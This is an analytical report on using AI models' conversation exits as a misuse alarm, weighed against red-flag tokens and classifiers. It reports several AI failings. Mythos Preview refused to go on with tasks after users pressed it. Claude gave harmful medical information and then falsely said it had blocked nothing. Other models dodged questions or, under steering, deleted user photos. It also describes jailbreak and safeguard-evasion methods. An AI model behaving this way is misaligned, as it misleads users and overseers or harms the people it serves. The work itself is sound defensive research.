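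| Long conversations | Model may forget the exit | Model may forget the exit | Model gets a reminder each time |
| Order of the options | No effect | No effect | Can change the answer |
| Visible to the user | Usually possible to hide | Hard to remove from the reply | Easy to remove |

The order of the options can greatly change how often a model chooses to leave. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, chose to leave 59% of the neutral conversations when the question listed leaving first, but only 11% when it listed continuing first. A provider can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed bias, because Claude 3.5 Haiku favored one position on some BailBench prompts and the other position on others. Asking the question both ways would help, but it would double the computation for a method that already needs a lot.

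The tool has problems despite its low rate of false exits. Claude 3.6 Sonnet used it surprisingly often on the neutral prompts. From the logs, Ensign and colleagues guess that the model may have used the tool to pass the user to someone better able to help, or to give the same user a fresh start. In another test, they gave Qwen a tool that only produced a random word, and the model used it to avoid answering awkward questions. So a model can call a tool to dodge a question or to try to help, without any preference for leaving.

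Which prompts the models left depended on the exit method, and that is harder to deal with. Rewording an exit mostly changed how often models left, not the kinds of prompt they left. The researchers thought the methods might differ because the tool and string are in the standing instructions, while the question arrives as a user message. But when they moved the question into the instructions, the pattern didn't match any of the original three.

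Given the disagreement, a provider could run both sensors. If each caught a different 10% of attacks, together they would catch 20%, but their false alarms would also add up. Requiring both to fire would reduce false alarms but miss most of the attacks. Choosing between these options would require labeled conversations, which the study doesn't have. The cost is easier to manage, since a provider could offer the tool in every chat and insert the question only in chats that already looked suspicious.

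### Evidence from newer models

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues, covers more recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that models try to end bad experiences when given the chance. According to the center's *CAIS Research Roundup*, one measure was whether a model would call a tool to end conversations that scored badly for the model's wellbeing.

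Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that the researchers got the scores by putting pairs of transcripts in a model's context, as though it had taken part in them, and asking which had made it happier. They then found the set of scores that best matched the model's choices. They classify experiences with scores below zero as bad for the model.

| Kind of conversation | Wellbeing score |
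|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Writing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| Violent threats by the user | −1.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| Jailbreak attempt | −1.63 |

Jailbreak attempts rank lowest, which agrees with the Qwen experiment and would help an alarm work. But a provider that set the cutoff at −1.5 would miss the average threat and the average fraud. Raising it to −1.1 would catch them but also flag people in crisis and marketers who want filler for a website. These are averages, so individual conversations in neighboring categories probably overlap as well. The ranking is only indirect evidence about exits, because it measures which conversations models say they prefer, not how often they leave them. The models were again judging transcripts they had not necessarily written, which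 could distort their choices as it did in the 2025 study.

### Reading the wish to leave from internal activity

Ensign and colleagues listed as an open question whether a probe could detect, with little compute, that a model is inclined to leave. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Unlike an exit, it would be invisible to the attacker and would let the provider adjust the threshold.

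*What drives LLM bail?*, a small study that its author submitted with an application to a research training program, looked for such a signal in Gemma-3-12B. The author compared the model's internal activity before it chose to leave with its activity before it chose to stay, using about 16,000 runs on BailBench prompts with the inserted question. The author found a single feature, or recurring pattern of activity, that controlled leaving. Strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model left but barely affected how often it refused. A separate pattern changed how often the model refused but barely affected how often it left. This is stronger evidence that leaving and refusing are distinct than the rates alone, at least in this model.

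The feature would make a poor alarm, though. In ordinary text it was most active on definitions, policies and lists of frequently asked questions, with no sign of discomfort. The author therefore suspected that explaining a choice makes the model more likely to leave. Requiring an explanation more than doubled the bail rate, and forbidding one halved it. A provider that watched this feature in normal traffic might flag people who asked for help understanding their insurance policy. A small change to the inserted question, such as dropping the optional journal, could therefore also greatly change the number of alarms.

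The same author repeated the setup on Kimi K2-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In thousands of runs, it rarely complied with a harmful request and then left. This is consistent with the 34% result, because these prompts had no jailbreaks and the two Qwen models also rarely left without refusing when there was no jailbreak. But the reasons Kimi gave when it did leave are worrying for the use of leaving as an alarm. In one case, it had written a revolutionary manifesto and decided that leaving would be "more thematically consistent". Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character, and if the model leaves only when the character would, an attacker could write a character who never wants to leave.

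Williams raises a related doubt about the wellbeing research, that its experiments don't clearly separate a state that works like pleasure or pain from a preference, a value judgment or role-play. An alarm could work without the model feeling anything, as long as its signal reliably followed attacks. Some evidence suggests that a probe could pick up such a signal. Ren and colleagues trained probes in 12 open models to predict which of two conversations a model would say it preferred. The probes were right 82.9% of the time, almost as often as scores fitted directly to the models' choices (84.6%). But the probes predicted preferences, not attacks, and a model can dislike a conversation with an innocent user.

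A more specific signal might separate some of those users from attackers. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a pattern in 25 open models that responds to descriptions of pain. In test conversations, it responded when someone directed harm at the model but not when the user was suffering. Patterns for fear and negative emotion responded to the user's suffering but not to harm directed at the model. Measuring both kinds of pattern might help a provider distinguish abusive users from users in crisis, two groups whose conversations had similar wellbeing scores.

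Tagliabue and colleagues didn't test whether the pattern predicts leaving, and their other results suggest that it may not. When they artificially strengthened the pattern in Qwen 2.5 models, the models chose buttons that caused harm, such as deleting the user's photos, in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% normally. The models chose these buttons even when doing so offered no relief, so the researchers concluded that the pattern disrupts how models avoid harm more than it drives them to escape. The pattern would also be of little use against a polite request for help with a weapon, since nothing in that conversation is aimed at the model.

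## A 2026 test of Claude with an exit tool

Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with simulated users who keep asking after a refusal, unlike those in BailBench. Mehta ran 208 conversations based on 24 scripts, each with five to eight user messages. A program sent the scripted messages regardless of what Claude replied. The messages were in lowercase with typos to make them look less like a test.

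Claude had an exit tool in 96 of the conversations and no tool in the other 112, which served as a comparison. Mehta worked alone and calls the experiment a "fun weekend project". A web version of the paper, *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*, gives the exact instructions. They paraphrase Anthropic's public rules for ending chats but don't require a warning or the user's confirmation, as the instructions in Anthropic's own apps do.

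### Which conversations Claude ended

| Kind of conversation | Conversations | Endings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks Claude to end the chat | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Persistent harmful requests | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Pointless loops, such as endless "ping" messages | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Ordinary frustration | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Verbal abuse | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Authority pressure ("you exist to serve me") | 12 | 0 | 0% |
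| Emotional dependency ("don't leave me") | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| User in crisis | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Claude stayed in all eight conversations with users in crisis, as instructed, but eight are too few to show that it always would. If it wrongly ended 20% of such conversations, it would still end none of the eight about one time in six.

Mehta had expected verbal abuse to be the most likely trigger because the instructions mentioned it. In one conversation, the user asked for a haiku and insulted Claude at every turn. Claude wrote one haiku after another without mentioning the insults, and at the end asked what the user needed. The scripts contained no slurs, and Mehta kept the worst categories fairly mild because Anthropic had not approved the study. The result is therefore little evidence of how Claude would respond to the extreme cruelty that Anthropic now prohibits, but a provider couldn't rely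 on the model ending conversations to find users who merely insult it.

Claude ended two conversations with frustrated users and none with abusive ones, which is odd but may be chance. If two endings fell at random among those 28 conversations, both would involve frustrated users about 17% of the time.

### The endings as an alarm

Suppose a provider used Claude's exits to detect harmful requests and treated all other conversations as innocent. The detection rate would be 50%, since Claude ended 8 of the 16 conversations with harmful requests. The false-positive rate and precision would depend on which endings the provider counted.

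| What counts as an alarm | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ending | 8 of 16 (50%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Any ending, leaving out chats where the user asked for it | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Only endings that Claude labeled as harmful requests | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0 of 80, if the labels were right | 8 of 8, if the labels were right |

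The last row is possible because Claude had to pick one of five labels whenever it called the tool. It chose the label for a user's request 12 times and the one for persistent harmful requests 8 times. Mehta reports only these totals, but they exactly match the numbers of endings in the two categories. If the labels went to the right conversations, they would remove every false alarm and require only one extra field in the tool. Even then, zero false alarms in 80 conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

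The detection rate of 8 out of 16 is also uncertain. Its standard 95% interval is about 28% to 72% if the conversations are independent. They may not be, because Mehta used only four scripts, running each in two wordings, twice per wording. If every run of a script had the same outcome, the evidence would amount to two scripts out of four, with an interval of about 15% to 85%.

Neither precision figure would be likely to hold in a real service. Excluding user-requested endings, 16 of the 84 conversations (19%) involved harmful requests, which is probably a far higher share than a provider would see. That raises precision. The test's false-positive rate may also be too high, which would lower precision, because the innocent conversations all involved rude, needy or distressed users or were pointless in some way. None was an ordinary request, such as help with a spreadsheet. If one in twenty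 innocent chats on a real service were this difficult and Claude never ended the rest, the false-positive rate would be about 0.3% instead of 6%.

The 50% detection rate applies only to users who persist. In a harmful conversation that Mehta quotes, Claude ended the chat at the fifth message, so an attacker who gave up after three refusals would not have set off the alarm. The rate falls to 25% (8 of 32 conversations) if the team also wants to catch verbal abuse.

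Even some of the alarms counted as correct are debatable. The user in the quoted conversation claimed to be a journalist writing about online radicalization and wanted the exact words recruiters use. Claude described the techniques in general terms, declined to write the lines and suggested published sources. Mehta's categories classify this as a harmful request, but a reviewer reading the transcript would see that the user might well be a journalist.

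### Harmful answers without an ending

In at least two of the 16 harmful conversations, Claude gave the user the information and never used the tool. Mehta describes two such conversations, but writes elsewhere in the paper that Claude kept refusing in every harmful conversation it didn't end.

A judge, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated every transcript and identified the two cases. Mehta then had Claude Opus 4.7 read all 16 harmful transcripts, and its ratings matched the judge's on the two cases and on eight conversations that the judge had marked as refusals. Mehta doesn't explain how the judge marked the other six, so there could be more than two. The program logged each tool call, so the record of endings doesn't depend on the judge. The number of harmful answers does, and two Anthropic models may miss the same kinds of harm.

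In the case that Mehta describes in detail, the user claimed to be a medical student and asked for medical information that could help someone cause harm. Claude immediately answered in full. In the next scripted message, the user complained that Claude was blocking the request, and Claude replied that it had blocked nothing. It then repeated the answer several times as the scripted requests continued. The second case was similar.

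Mehta concludes that an exit tool depends on how the model has already judged the request. Claude treated the student's request as legitimate, so it had no reason to end the conversation. Some jailbreaks work the same way, by making a harmful request look acceptable. A model fooled by one of these would neither refuse nor end the conversation, so there would be no alarm.

Other jailbreaks may get an answer from a model that still treats the request as harmful. Such a model could still tend to leave, which would fit the Qwen experiment, where jailbreaks made the models refuse less but leave more. Mehta's two conversations don't contradict that result. If Claude left 34% of the conversations in which it complied, the highest rate with Qwen, there would still be about a 44% chance that it would stay in both. A false claim to be a student is also a much simpler trick than the jailbreaks Ensign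 and colleagues used. A more direct test would run known jailbreaks against a model with an exit tool and compare how often it left after they succeeded and after they failed.

### Whether the tool weakens refusals

An exit tool would not be worth adding if it made the model easier to attack. Mehta expected Claude to be firmer when it could leave. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including how firmly Claude held its position and how much it tried to placate the user. With the tool available, firmness barely changed in the harmful conversations (+0.06), but placating rose by 0.44 in those conversations and by 0.47 in the abusive ones.

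The evidence for this softening is weak. The 95% intervals for the two increases, 0.06 to 0.88 and 0.02 to 0.92, barely exclude zero. Mehta's main table contains 24 comparisons (three scores in eight categories), so one or two intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the tool had no effect. Mehta suggests that the words "last resort" may have made Claude reluctant to escalate. Mehta doesn't report whether Claude gave harmful answers more often with the tool than without it, which would be more useful to know for security.

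### How much models value an exit

Claude may have put up with the insults because it preferred trying to help over leaving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, describes about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation. The model consistently described interactions with abusive users as negative and said it wanted an exit tool wherever Anthropic deployed it, but in most cases it said it would rather try to help them than leave.

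Anthropic then made models choose between changes meant to benefit them and being slightly more helpful, for example by saving a user several hours of work. On average, five models preferred the ability to end interactions 23% of the time, the lowest figure Anthropic gives for any of the changes. They preferred being able to form lasting relationships 88% of the time.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which depend heavily on how Anthropic worded the question. Across all the changes, Claude Opus 4.6 put its own welfare ahead of minor helpfulness 47% of the time when the wording was neutral. That rose to 80% when Anthropic mentioned its welfare team, and to 90% when Anthropic added that training may lead models to undervalue their welfare. The ranking can also depend on the method. In three long interviews, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview internal documents about its development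 and let it question a researcher. The lack of an exit tool in Claude Code was one of only two concerns it consistently ranked highly in those interviews.

Later models differ too. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 4.7, the model's only concern was the ability to end conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this ability was again among the least preferred changes. But Opus 4.8 chose it 36 percentage points more often for another copy than for itself, although it was no more generous to the other copy overall. A provider might therefore get more alarms by asking a second copy whether the first should leave, but Anthropic tested only stated preferences.

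Models released since then have had other priorities. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 put more weight on having a say in its training and its successor's development, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 most often chose to receive information, for example about its harmful mistakes. The most frequent concern of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was that their reports about themselves might be unreliable.

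These preferences also don't establish a detection rate, because a model could place little value on having an exit in general and still use it during most attacks, which are a small part of its work. What models report can also differ from what they do. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose.

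Anthropic's data on real conversations are more discouraging for an alarm. The company looked for signs of negative emotion in the replies of existing models on Claude.ai and found them in 1.7% of conversations. Of these, 97% involved a failed task and a critical user, 8.6% involved strongly abusive language, and only 1.5% involved a jailbreak (the groups overlap). At these rates, 100,000 conversations would include about 1,700 with signs of negative emotion, and roughly 26 of those would involve a jailbreak.

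A model can show negative emotion, such as frustration, without ending the conversation. But failed tasks can also make a model more likely to stop, which would add false alarms. Several Anthropic users reported that Mythos Preview gave up on a task, called it too difficult and refused to continue even after they pressed it.

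## How rare attacks make most alarms false

Even if a model almost never ended innocent conversations, most of the conversations it ended could still be false alarms, because innocent conversations vastly outnumber attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. It concludes that the programs' false-positive rate limits their usefulness more than the share of intrusions they catch does.

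The 2000 journal version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* uses the example of a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer. The site's computers log 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each affects ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
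|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The detector flags all 20 intrusion records in both the first and last rows, but it also flags about 10 innocent records in the first and about 1,000 in the last. Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate makes nearly every alarm false. Doubling the detection rate improves the odds that an alarm is real as much as halving the false-positive rate does, but the detection rate can't go above 100%, while false-positive rates can differ by factors of thousands.

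Axelsson therefore asked for a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 and compared that target with published tests of real detectors. Several had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, at which only between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be real. A few came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that their results would hold on real networks.

### Ten million conversations a day

The same calculation applies to endings. If a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 is an attack, and the model ends half of the attacks, then there are 1,000 attacks and 500 true alarms a day.

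| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.06% | 500 | 6,000 | 8% |
| 7% | 500 | 700,000 | 0.07% |

The rates of 0.06% and 7% are the ends of Ensign and colleagues' corrected range for how often models left real conversations. Using them as false-positive rates assumes that nearly all of those conversations were innocent. If half were attacks, the lower rate would fall to 0.03% and precision would rise to 14%. The 50% detection rate is the share of persistent harmful conversations that Claude ended in Mehta's test.

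Combining the two sources probably overstates the alarm's precision, because a model that leaves only 0.06% of conversations may also stay through most attacks. If it left only 4.4% of them, the rough estimate for a typical open model on BailBench's single harmful messages, there would be 44 true alarms and 6,000 false ones, a precision of 0.7%. Even a model that ended every attack would reach only 14% with the same number of false alarms.

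A false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one innocent conversation in 20,000, is also difficult to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a provider would need to test about 60,000 innocent conversations and get no false alarms. Tests of jailbreak detectors are usually much smaller. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on sets of 500 prompts from real users, where one false alarm gives a measured rate of 0.2%.

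Their results suggest that detectors built to find jailbreaks have the same problem. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, the best detector that reads a model's internal activity caught an average of 41.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the real users' prompts. In the example above, those rates would produce 416 true alarms and about 40,000 false ones, a precision of 1%.

The provider also learns very little when a conversation stays open. The 500 missed attacks are spread among almost 10 million conversations without an alarm, so the chance that any given one is an attack falls only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

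### The cost of reading the alarms

At the 0.06% rate, the provider gets 6,500 alarms a day. If each transcript takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes about 540 hours, or 68 people reading for eight hours every day. At the 7% rate, it would take about 7,300 people.

An alarm with 8% precision can still be useful. Reviewers would spend about 65 minutes for each attack they found, compared with more than 800 hours if they picked transcripts at random. A team of ten could read 960 flagged transcripts a day and find about 74 attacks. They would never see most of the other 426 flagged attacks, so low precision limits how many of the attacks the alarm detects a small team can find.

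A provider can avoid this labor by responding automatically. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier fired, the system passed the request to a less capable model. Anthropic knew that many of these requests would be innocent but accepted the errors because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. No one had to read a transcript, but users with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results got answers from the weaker model. An August 2026 update cut switches to that model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

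If endings were handled the same way, low precision would burden users instead of reviewers. At 8% precision, about twelve innocent conversations would trigger the response for every attack that did. That might be acceptable if the response only sent the user's next chat to a weaker model, but a ban would be much harder to justify.

### Conversations already under suspicion

A provider can raise precision by checking endings only in conversations it already suspects for another reason. Suppose a filter picks out 100,000 of the 10 million conversations, including all 1,000 attacks, so that one in 100 is an attack. The model again ends 500 of the attacks, but at a false-positive rate of 0.06% it ends only 59 of the 99,000 innocent conversations. Precision rises to 89%, and the time needed to read the ended conversations falls from 540 hours to 47.

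That would require a very good filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe that takes little compute reads Claude's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that takes more. The system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even if a similar filter missed no attacks, passing on 5.5% of the conversations in the example would leave 1 attack in every 550, and the precision of endings would be about 60%.

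The calculation also assumes that the model is no more likely to end an innocent conversation that looks suspicious than an ordinary one, which is doubtful. A filter might pick out elaborate role-play, for instance, which also makes some models leave. In Mehta's test, Claude ended about 6% of the difficult innocent conversations in which the user hadn't asked it to leave. At that rate it would end about 5,800 of the 99,000 innocent conversations in the filtered group, and precision would be 8% again.

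Mehta made those conversations difficult on purpose, so the rate in a real filtered group is probably between 0.06% and 6%. A provider could measure that rate by reading a sample of endings from the group.

### Repeated endings and independent signals

Repeated endings on one account can also be strong evidence of an attacker. Assume 10 million accounts each have two conversations, and 1,000 of those accounts belong to attackers who attack in both. If every ending is independent, the model ends both conversations for 250 attackers and about four innocent users. About 99% of accounts with two endings would belong to attackers.

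But innocent users don't all have the same chance of a false alarm. Suppose the model ends 6% of conversations with 1% of innocent users, because of the topics they discuss, and never ends a conversation with the rest. The average false-positive rate is still 0.06%, but about 360 innocent users, rather than four, now have two conversations ended. Precision falls from 99% to 41%.

Real users do seem to cluster like this. For example, Ensign and colleagues traced 728 conversations about fish to what was probably one person.

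Attackers can also differ from each other. If the model always ended conversations with half of them and never with the other half, 500 attackers would have two endings and precision would recover to 58%, but the provider would never catch the other half this way.

Two endings in two chats are much stronger evidence of an attack than two in a hundred. With a false-positive rate of 0.06% and independent errors, about 0.17% of innocent users would have at least two endings after a hundred chats, or about 17,000 people among 10 million accounts. Even if all 1,000 attackers also had at least two endings, precision would be under 6%. A provider should therefore compare the number of endings with the number of conversations, and give old endings less weight.

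*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines when to act on a detector's signals of a computer break-in, given that hackers are a small share of a system's users. Acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative.

A provider could combine an ending with a different detector instead of waiting for a second ending. This works best if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that their probe and two separate classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts. The two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

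That experiment supports using different kinds of detector, but its agreement scores were measured on jailbreak attempts, so they are weak evidence about whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same innocent conversations. A model's decision to leave also comes from the internal activity that a probe measures, so endings might share more errors with a probe than with a separate classifier.

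A provider with enough traffic could check whether the two signals' errors are independent. If the model ends 0.06% of innocent conversations and a classifier flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, independent errors would coincide in about six out of 10 million. If reviewers found 600 instead, combining the signals would produce a hundred times as many false alarms as the assumption of independence predicts.

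### How common attacks are in real traffic

All of these figures depend on the assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, and no provider seems to have published a reliable one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminal and state-backed operations that used Claude, but the company chose the cases because they were notable, so counting them can't provide a base rate.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system for detecting one kind of misuse in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes both true and false alarms and leaves out attacks the system missed. It also depends on the classifier, since an earlier version flagged 0.38%.

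Anthropic's contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on these chats for eleven months. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all of them for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of the flagged transcripts, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The search had flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. Even if every flag was wrong, its false-positive rate was slightly lower than the one Axelsson asked for, yet it found no clear attacker. Because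 staff knew where the transcripts came from, they could set aside most of the alarms and read only a sample of 30 from the exercises.

At the other end of the range, about 3% to 4% of conversations were in groups of similar conversations that Anthropic redacted or removed from usage data it shared with outside researchers. Anthropic redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but left in most descriptions of misuse, so the percentage omits a lot of misuse. It may also include innocent conversations in the redacted groups.

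The table below treats each of these figures as if it were a base rate and keeps the detection rate at 50% and the false-positive rate at 0.06%. It also includes the estimate from PreAct-Bench, a monitoring test.

| Figure used as the base rate | Share of traffic | Precision of endings |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor transcripts that staff had to read | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.04% |
| Assumed in the main example | 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
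| Queries flagged for weapons risks | 1 in 2,000 | 29% |
| Conversations in redacted or removed groups | 3–4% | 96–97% |
| PreAct-Bench's estimate | 8% | 99% |

Precision could therefore be almost anything, depending on which figure is closest to the provider's real traffic and what the provider wants to catch. But the high figures at the bottom are misleading. They combine broader definitions of misuse, which include polite requests such as the one for a fraudulent letter, with a 50% detection rate that came from users who persisted after refusals. The detection rate would probably fall as the definition widened.

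Account bans are even less useful as a base rate. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, about 16 times the 690,000 in Anthropic (2025) for the same period a year earlier. The 2026 total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, and Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts. Axelsson expected innocent activity to grow faster than intrusions, which would make precision worse over time. The rise in bans could mean the opposite is happening at Anthropic, but it could also come from better detection or people opening many accounts.

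### Messages, conversations and accounts

The false-positive rate and the base rate must also use the same unit, such as messages or conversations. If the 0.06% applied to each message, and every conversation had ten messages with independent errors, about 0.6% of innocent conversations would contain a false alarm. False alarms would rise from about 6,000 to about 60,000 a day, and precision would fall below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, so their 0.05% can't be used directly as a rate for whole conversations.

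Ensign and colleagues counted conversations rather than messages for a related reason. A model might choose to leave at every message of one long chat, but a working exit would close the chat the first time, so counting messages would give that chat too much weight.

Counting accounts instead of conversations changes the result again, even with the same traffic. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts, about ten each, and the provider flags every account with at least one conversation that the model ended.

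| Source of the 1,000 attacks | Attackers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision by account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one attack each | About 500 | About 6,000 | 8% |
| 10 people, 100 attacks each | 10 | About 6,000 | 0.2% |

The second row has lower precision, but it is much easier for a security team to handle because each of the ten attackers would have about 50 endings, while almost every innocent user would have one. Reviewers who started with the accounts with the most endings would quickly find all ten attackers, along with anyone like the user who wrote about fish.

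An account isn't always one person, though. Anthropic's report on misuse describes an attacker who spent about three weeks using a stolen key to an AI service. Counting endings by account would attribute the attacker's endings to the key's owner, and the owner's earlier innocent use could make the account look safer than it was. If an attacker instead opened a new account for each attempt, no account would have a second ending.

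Axelsson raised another difficulty with choosing a unit, which is deciding how much activity a detector must examine before we can say it missed an attack. If a user makes three attempts in separate chats and the model ends only the last, counting by conversation gives two misses and one detection, while counting by account gives one detection and no misses. Counting by account is more useful to a provider trying to identify attackers, but it doesn't show whether the user got the dangerous answer in one of the first two chats.

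## Alarms built for the purpose: red-flag tokens and misuse classifiers

A security team that considers using conversation endings as an alarm will probably already have one designed to detect misuse. Most of these are classifiers that check what the user and the model write, but researchers have also trained models to mark their own harmful answers. The team therefore needs to know which attacks its existing alarm misses but endings would reveal.

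### Red-flag tokens

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) set aside one token that never occurs in normal text and trained models to produce it when an answer is harmful or about to become harmful. Like a choice to end the conversation, this signal comes from the model that is talking to the user. But the token serves only as a detector, and the model continues its answer after producing it.

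The training data included harmful requests with harmful answers, which the researchers obtained by disabling a model's refusals. They inserted the token at a random point in each answer, usually near the beginning. Training then reduced the sum of three penalties:

total penalty = a × missing flag + b × change after the flag + c × change in harmless conversations

The weights a, b and c set how much each penalty matters. The "missing flag" penalty is high when the model gives the token a low probability at the positions leading up to the insertion point. The two "change" penalties measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

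Red-flag training teaches a model to insert a flag into a harmful answer and leave the rest nearly unchanged, whereas ordinary safety training teaches it to refuse. Changing so little helps preserve the model's abilities, but it doesn't make the answer safer, so the provider has to stop flagged text from reaching the user.

Users never need to see the token, because the provider's software receives the output first and can delete it. The software can also flag an answer before the model writes the token. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Xhonneux and colleagues counted an answer as flagged once the red-flag token's probability passed a cutoff, which was 0.1% for two models and 1% for a third. A provider could raise or lower that cutoff, which it can't do with a model's choice to end a conversation.

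The researchers attacked three small open models with 159 harmful prompts. In one attack, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer so it seemed to have already agreed. In another, they asked the same question up to 16 times to get one bad answer. The defense succeeded almost every time against both. But they counted a defense as successful if the model either refused or produced the red-flag token, so this isn't a detection rate for the token alone. The original models did worse than the trained ones, which suggests that the token caught many answers the models hadn't refused.

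The token was less reliable when attackers could change the model. Disabling refusals left the token working in Llama 3.2 but not in Mistral or Phi-3.5. That attack requires a copy of the model, and no provider is monitoring a copy that the attacker runs. Some providers do let customers train a model further without giving them a copy, and training on about 100 harmful examples can remove the model's safety training. Xhonneux and colleagues recovered much of the detection in Llama by storing the red-flag training as a separate set of changes to the model and applying it again after the attack.

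The evidence on false alarms is limited because the harmless test set also had only 159 prompts, 40 of them worded much like the harmful ones. A single false alarm would give a rate of 0.6%, ten times the 0.06% that already made most endings false alarms in the example of ten million conversations. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could be nearly 2%.

When a harmful request followed several harmless exchanges, the probability of the red-flag token didn't fall as the conversation grew, although the longest conversations had only about 2,000 tokens. This result bears on Ensign and colleagues' worry that models might forget an exit tool in long conversations.

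A red flag might also have fired in Mehta's conversation with the supposed medical student, where Claude gave a harmful answer and had no reason to end the conversation. The model is trained to produce the flag when the text is harmful, whether or not it would refuse to write that text. But if a cover story makes the text seem harmless to the model, the flag could fail for the same reason that the model doesn't end the conversation. None of the attacks that Xhonneux and colleagues describe gave the model an innocent reason for the request.

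### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate from the model they protect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. For chemical weapons, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

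A model trained only to be helpful then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also added harmless conversations from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

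One classifier checked the user's input. Another read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If that estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. A delay of a few seconds can matter. During testing, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier fired, and one of them briefly seemed to have beaten the system.

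The best-known results come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions.

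The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a participant in a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, discovered one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

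### The 2026 version

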